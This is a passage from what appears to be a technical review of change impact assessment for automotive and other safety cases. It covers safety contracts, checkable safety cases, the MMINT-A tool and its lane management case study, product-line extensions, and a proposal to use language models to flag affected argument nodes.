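Other researchers have tried different ways to limit false alarms. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Maintenance of Systems and Safety Cases*, Jaradat and Bate (2017) use failure probabilities. They start from a fault tree, a diagram that shows how failures of single components combine to cause one unwanted event, with a probability for each failure. They then use sensitivity analysis to find the highest failure probability each event can have without the system exceeding its safety limit. Engineers record these limits in "safety contracts" attached to the matching claims in the safety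 case. When a component changes, they check its new failure probability against the contract. If it is within the limit, the argument above the claim can stay as it is.

Their example is an aircraft's brake control unit, which has two channels, each with its own power supply. The unit may lose the braking commands on at most 33 flights in a million, and the current design does so on about 1.5. Each channel's contract allows it about 1,018 failures per million flights. Jaradat and Bate try out three replacement power supplies, all less reliable than the current one, which fails 67.5 times per million flights:

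| New supply: failures per million flights | Braking commands lost per million flights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1.7 | Each channel stays within its contract, and the argument stands |
| 5,000 | About 28 | Both channels break their contracts, but spare margin elsewhere in the tree makes up for it |
| 6,000 | About 39 | The system breaks its limit and needs major changes |

A method that uses only trace links would flag the same claims in all three cases, because the engineers have changed the power supply in each one.

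Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities assumes that the channels fail independently, but both would use the same new model of supply. With the 5,000-failure supply, if one failure in a hundred disabled both channels at once, that alone would add about 50 losses per million flights and break the limit. Jaradat and Bate acknowledge that the method also suits only a narrow range of changes. Each contract assumes that the fault tree's logic stays the same, and removing the sliding door's switch would change it. Software faults, which come from the design and not from wear, are also hard to express as a failure rate.

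In *Checkable Safety Cases* (2020), Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues take an approach much closer to T2. They replace some free-text goals with standard types of claim, such as "this requirement is satisfied", and connect each claim to an element of an engineering model. For each type, they define which changes make the claim inconsistent with the models, so a program can check every claim of that type automatically.

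They try this on a driver assistance system for crossing intersections. When engineers add a requirement to use cameras for short-range sensing, the program warns that the safety case has no goal stating that the system meets it. Kokaly's algorithm cannot give this warning because it only marks existing elements. When engineers delete a requirement to detect small objects and potholes, the program reports that a goal refers to a requirement that no longer exists. T2 needs an expert to judge every trace link, whereas a rule for a type of claim needs only one judgement, which applies to every claim of that type.

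Cârlan and colleagues call the impact analysis in MMINT-A, the tool that Kokaly's group later built, "too conservative", because any change to a part marks the linked elements for revision. They cite the 2017 paper for this, but the criticism applies to its base algorithm and not to T2, which addresses the same problem. They also write that their own checks identify only elements that are actually affected. This seems too strong, because the checks treat verification results as outdated after any modification to the verified component, even if the results would stay the same. Cârlan and colleagues leave the question of which changes need no new verification to future work.

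Their approach can also miss affected parts of the safety case, because a change produces no warning if nobody has written a rule for it. They suggest falling back on MMINT-A for such changes, which is a sensible way to combine precise checks for common changes with a cautious method for the rest. They also expect practical obstacles, because many companies keep their safety documents as plain text and their tools do not always give other programs access to the models.

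### A later review of the field

In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed the literature from 2000 to 2020 and found 65 papers on 26 approaches. They conclude that existing approaches are "pessimistic", meaning that they identify more elements as affected than really are. Their comparison table lists 17 of the 26 as prone to false positives. Fifteen find only the elements that a change affects directly and do not follow the effects through the argument, and only two quantify the size of an impact.

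MMINT-A does comparatively well on automation. It is among the minority of tools that also trace indirect effects, and according to the review, it checks ASIL decomposition. But the review lists it among the tools that are prone to false positives and don't assess impact quantitatively. The review contradicts itself on whether MMINT-A helps engineers update the safety case. Its table shows no such help, but its text includes MMINT-A among the tools that suggest new claims when engineers add something to the system.

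The reviewers based these ratings on publications. They did not run the tools on the same changes and count false alarms, and they warn that they may have misread approaches with little documentation. Two of the three reviewers also co-wrote the paper on checkable safety cases, an approach their table rates as free of false positives. The verdict on MMINT-A is still hard to dispute, since Kokaly and colleagues themselves describe the base algorithm as conservative. Cârlan and colleagues also endorse the idea behind T2. Citing the 2017 paper, they recommend that safety cases record which specific system changes each part is sensitive to.

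## The software tool, the lane management case study and later work

In 2018 the group published MMINT-A, a program that carries out the 2017 method. According to Nick Fung's project page, *MMINT-A*, Fung wrote the program during a master's degree at Toronto under Chechik, and Kokaly supplied the specification and helped with testing. The program extends MMINT, the group's general tool for model management.

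### What the engineer supplies and sees

The engineer gives MMINT-A the design models and the links between them, the safety case, the trace links, and a list of the elements that the change deletes or modifies. In the version Kokaly describes, the tool handles simplified class diagrams, sequence diagrams and state machines. Trace links can lead only to such models, so the analysis cannot include a requirements document written in ordinary prose.

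MMINT-A returns the GSN diagram with a symbol on each element: an exclamation mark for "revise", a circular arrow for "recheck" and a tick for "reuse". One table lists the number of elements with each mark, and another lists the source of each mark. An engineer can use the second table to see, for instance, that a goal needs revising because of a change to the redundant switch. The table should also make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

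The program divides "recheck" into "recheck content" and "recheck state". "Recheck content" means that an element's wording may be out of date. "Recheck state" means that the wording stands, but a goal may no longer be true or a piece of evidence may no longer be current. In general, an element gets "recheck content" if a trace link connects it to an affected part of the design, and a goal gets "recheck state" if only the argument beneath it is in doubt. (Kokaly's table of rules gives "recheck content" in the second case too, but the list of steps and the later results use "recheck state".) The distinction helps to show which rechecks might be automated, since checking content requires reading the text.

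Each goal's ASIL is a separate node with its own mark, which implements part of technique T6. If a change forces a revision of one of the two goals that share a split requirement, the program also marks that goal's ASIL, the decomposition strategy and the claim of independence for rechecking. Taken literally, this rule would not mark the most important ASIL in the sliding door example. The goal about the removed switch needs revising, but the ASIL that has to rise from B to C belongs to the surviving goal about the door unit. Kokaly mentions the ASILs of both goals when describing the output, so the program may do more than the written rule requires.

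MMINT-A also simplifies the algorithm by ignoring added elements. It slices only the old design, assuming that a new part can affect existing parts only through the modifications and deletions needed to fit it in. That works if engineers record all of those changes. Suppose the manufacturer adds a receiver that lets a phone app power the door's actuator directly. The actuator stays the same, so an engineer may list only the new receiver. MMINT-A would then mark the claim that the actuator runs only when the door unit powers it as "reuse", although the claim is now false. Slicing the new design from the receiver could have led to the actuator and then to the claim.

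Kokaly first ran the program on the sliding door, using a safety case with 22 nodes: eight goals, eight strategies and six solutions. After the redundant switch was removed, the program's marks matched those the group had worked out by hand. This is a reasonable check that the program follows the rules, but a weak test of the rules themselves, because the group had developed them on the same example.

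### The lane management system

For a larger trial, Kokaly chose a lane management system, which warns drivers who drift out of their lane and can steer or brake to bring the car back. The design consists of nine models: a class diagram, four sequence diagrams and four state machines. It came from a 2014 requirements document by Blazy, DeLine, Frey and Miller.

Kokaly wrote the safety case, starting from two hazards. The system might fail without telling the driver (ASIL A), or it might prevent the driver from taking back control of the steering (ASIL B). The finished argument has 100 nodes: 26 goals, 28 strategies, 20 solutions, 2 contexts and 24 ASILs. Kokaly also made the trace links by hand and chose the changes to test.

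To compare the tool with manual work, Kokaly used the group's cost formula without the term for identifiers, again counting 2 units for a revision and 1 for a recheck. Kokaly assumed that an engineer working manually would recheck each node once, which came to 100 units for every change.

| Change | Revise | Recheck | Total flagged | Cost | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the audible alarm | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 82% |
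| Modify path prediction | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Modify TurnOff in the lane centring subsystem | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 76% |
| Modify TurnOff in the lane keeping subsystem | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 72% |

The change to path prediction best shows why an engineer might want such a tool. No trace link connects path prediction to the safety case, so someone following only direct links would have flagged nothing. MMINT-A flagged 20 nodes by going through other parts of the design, more than it flagged for the alarm, which has direct links to two goals and two solutions.

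TurnOff is the function that switches a subsystem off. Kokaly presents the two TurnOff changes as an example of comparing design options before choosing one. An engineer could use the counts of 24 and 28 to see which change would affect the safety case less, although a few missing or extra trace links could easily reverse such a small difference.

### What the savings figures measure

The claimed savings of 72 to 82% depend heavily on the manual baseline, which assumes that an engineer rereads the entire safety case. Few engineers would do that after a change to one function. Kokaly acknowledges that there may be smarter ways to work by hand, but explains that the baseline assumes the worst case because these methods vary with the engineer's expertise and nobody has studied them systematically.

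The baseline also includes many nodes that an engineer could skip with little thought. In the three changes that only modify something, MMINT-A marked every strategy, context and ASIL as "reuse", which accounts for 54 of the 100 nodes. If the manual method had to cover only the 46 goals and solutions, the savings would fall to 57% for path prediction and to 48% and 39% for the two TurnOff changes. For the lane keeping change, MMINT-A flagged 19 of the 26 goals.

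These three changes required no revisions, so the calculated saving is just the share of nodes that the tool did not flag. For the alarm, the baseline slightly understates the tool's saving, because it counts 100 rechecks for the manual method but not the four revisions that the engineer would have to make anyway.

The calculation leaves out the effort of making trace links. The four savings add up to 310 units, so if making the links took Kokaly as much effort as 310 rechecks, the tool would have saved no effort overall across the four changes. Later changes would take less effort, but someone would have to keep the links up to date. Kokaly accepts that links take a lot of effort to create and maintain, and that engineers have to weigh this effort against more precise results.

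A more serious problem is that nobody checked whether the flagged nodes were affected or whether the tool had missed any affected ones. Kokaly begins the case study by saying that a good assessment should find all the affected elements and few others, but then measures only how many elements the tool flags. By that measure, a tool that misses affected nodes looks better than one that finds them.

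The trace links were incomplete because Kokaly linked the safety case only to the class diagram and recorded only the obvious links. The proof of soundness assumes complete links, so its guarantee does not apply to these results. A missing link can only reduce the number of flagged nodes, so the gaps may have made the savings look larger.

The results also depend on how MMINT-A treats modified elements. It marks an element "revise" only if the element refers to something deleted. Each TurnOff function has direct links to one goal and one solution, and both would be marked "revise" under the rules in the text of the 2017 paper. The costs would then be at least 26 and 30 instead of 24 and 28, with extra rechecks for the neighbouring strategies. The practical harm is small, since an engineer who sees "recheck content" already knows that the wording may need to change.

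Kokaly concludes that the method "may have significant impact in practice" and plans to test this on a larger system with an assurance engineer from industry, since none took part in the case study. Kokaly also plans to make a better estimate of manual effort, run a usability study with the group's industrial partner, and add the techniques for reducing false alarms to the program. The case study tested the cautious base algorithm with only the ASIL rule added, so it gives little evidence of how well the full 2017 proposal would work.

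### Checking the repaired argument

Engineers using MMINT-A must repair the safety case themselves, and a repair can introduce new mistakes. For example, deleting a goal may leave the goal above it without enough support. In *Assurance Case Property Checking with MMINT-A and OCL* (2020), Fung, Kokaly and colleagues argue that engineers and assessors should be able to query an assurance case with a program. OCL is a standard language for writing precise conditions on models. Checks written in OCL can complement impact assessment by finding structural gaps, but they cannot establish whether a well-formed claim is true.

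Di Sandro, Selim and colleagues (2020) then extended the program in *MMINT-A 2.0* so that users could create, analyze and evolve several kinds of safety model, including fault trees as well as safety cases. By 2023 the group was presenting MMINT-A as a general framework for model-based safety assurance. The move from single products to product lines was more important for work on change impact.

### From one car to a product line

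Carmakers often sell many versions of a system with different features. Ten optional features allow up to 1,024 products, too many to assess one at a time. The 2016 research agenda listed this problem as P5. Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021), in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, addressed it for impact assessment by running the 2017 algorithm on a whole product line at once.

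Their version attaches a condition to every design element, trace link and safety case element, stating which products contain it. The marks have conditions too. In a small part of the lane management system, for example, two goals and three solutions need rechecking after a change to the visual warning, but only in products with that feature. Some of these elements belong to every product, and products without the feature can reuse them unchanged.

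The new algorithm has to give the same answer as the old one for each product. If *f* is the original algorithm, *f*′ the product-line version, *L* the product line and *ρ* a choice of features, the requirement is

*f*′(*L*)|*ρ* = *f*(*L*|*ρ*)

where "|*ρ*" means "keep only what belongs to the product with these features". The engineer can assess the whole line and then pick out one car, or pick out the car first and assess it alone, and the marks must match. Shahin and colleagues proved this in the theorem prover Lean.

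The theorem is narrower than the one Kokaly wanted to check in this way. It shows that the two algorithms agree, but not that either finds every affected element. It also takes the slicers as given, provided that their product-line versions match the originals.

The worked examples use a "backward" slicer, which collects the elements that might influence a given element. In a safety case, the slicer goes from a goal down to its evidence, but doubt about a goal should also spread up to the goals that rely on it. In Kokaly's case study, revising goal G18 led to a recheck of goal G5. In the second example by Shahin and colleagues, G18 is rechecked but G5, which is also in the diagram, is not. The Lean proof cannot detect such an error because both algorithms would make it in the same way.

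The Lean version also resolves the disagreement over modified elements by matching the pseudocode, so only deletions lead to "revise". Both worked examples involve modifications, and neither produces any revisions. Shahin and colleagues had not yet built the product-line version into MMINT-A, but they were working with an industrial partner to apply it to the partner's assurance cases.

### Asking whether the argument still holds

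In November 2025 the group published a different approach in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the names of the three marks but changes their meaning. "Reuse" now means that a claim or argument still has adequate support, "revise" means that it does not, and "recheck" means that the analysis cannot determine whether it does. The analysis now addresses whether a change has broken the argument, as well as which elements it might affect.

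To answer this, a program needs to know how each step of the argument works. Murphy and colleagues therefore build arguments from formal templates. One template covers a claim about every item in a set by creating a subgoal for each item. The analysis after a change has two passes:

1. The first pass goes down from the top goal. It updates references to the changed models and applies the templates again where necessary. If this produces a subgoal that the old argument lacks, the strategy gets "revise". Subgoals that are no longer needed drop out.
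2. The second pass goes up from the evidence. If a suitable analysis is available, the program uses it to find out whether the old evidence still supports its claim. Otherwise the evidence gets "recheck". Each goal then takes the worst mark among its strategy and subgoals, with "revise" worse than "recheck" and "recheck" worse than "reuse".

Murphy and colleagues give the example of a system with three alarm states. For each one, the argument has a subgoal stating that the system eventually reaches a safe state after that alarm. When engineers add a fourth alarm, the program finds it in the new model and reports that the argument needs a fourth subgoal. The existing three can stay if their evidence is still good. Kokaly's algorithm could not report the missing subgoal.

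The new method can also avoid some of the repeated work that trace links alone would trigger. In the same example, the evidence comes from model checking, an automatic search for ways in which a model could violate a requirement. Comparing the old and new models takes less work than repeating the check, and can sometimes show that the earlier result still applies. This comparison partly replaces the expert's tables used in techniques T2 and T5 with an analysis that can be proved correct.

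The drawback is that the safety case must be much more formal. If an engineer wrote a strategy by hand instead of using a template, the program marks it and everything below it "recheck". In an ordinary safety case written in free prose, it could mark nearly the whole argument this way. Murphy and colleagues also assume that claims which do not refer to a system model never lose their support. An expert's judgement that a formal requirement captures the intended meaning of "safe" would therefore keep its "reuse" mark, even if a system change had made that judgement out of date.

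For a product line, the analysis sorts the products into three groups, one for each mark. Suppose engineers modify feature B and add feature C, and have no analysis to determine whether the old evidence still applies. Products with neither feature keep their assurance, those with B but not C need a recheck, and those with C have no assurance yet. The company could release an update for the first group while engineers work on the others. Murphy and colleagues built the method into an extension of MMINT-A and tried it on a product line of medical devices.

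### Language models instead of trace links

In another line of work, researchers try to avoid both formal templates and trace links. *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs* (2024), a two-page vision paper by Viger, Murphy and colleagues, including Chechik, discusses using large language models for impact assessment. Viger described the proposal further in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk at a software certification meeting in May 2025. The engineer gives the model background on the safety case and describes the planned change. The model lists the nodes it identifies as affected, with reasons, and the engineer updates the argument by hand.

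This could help where the earlier method is weakest. A language model might identify "the backup barrier" as the redundant switch even if nobody recorded a link. The model could also use the meaning of a claim, not just the parts it mentions. But it isn't guaranteed to find every affected node.

Viger warns that the model may suggest irrelevant nodes or omit critical ones. Omissions are more dangerous, as they were in the experts' tables. Viger's talk also covers using language models to raise doubts about a safety case. A mistaken suggestion there mainly wastes the engineer's time, whereas a mistake in impact assessment can create false confidence.

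By May 2025 the group had only preliminary results, and Viger was still testing a wider range of changes and safety cases. The language models were effective at tightly constrained tasks, such as correcting typographical errors or replacing every instance of one argument pattern with another. These tasks are much easier than tracing the effect of a new path prediction algorithm, and a conventional search could do some of the same work. Language models have improved considerably since then, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

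Viger presents language models as a supplement to other methods. One way to combine them would be to have a model propose missing trace links, which an engineer would confirm before running the algorithm. In 2019, Kokaly had already suggested using natural language processing to find links. An overlooked link could still leave an affected claim undetected, but the engineer could inspect and correct the recorded links and reuse them for the next change.
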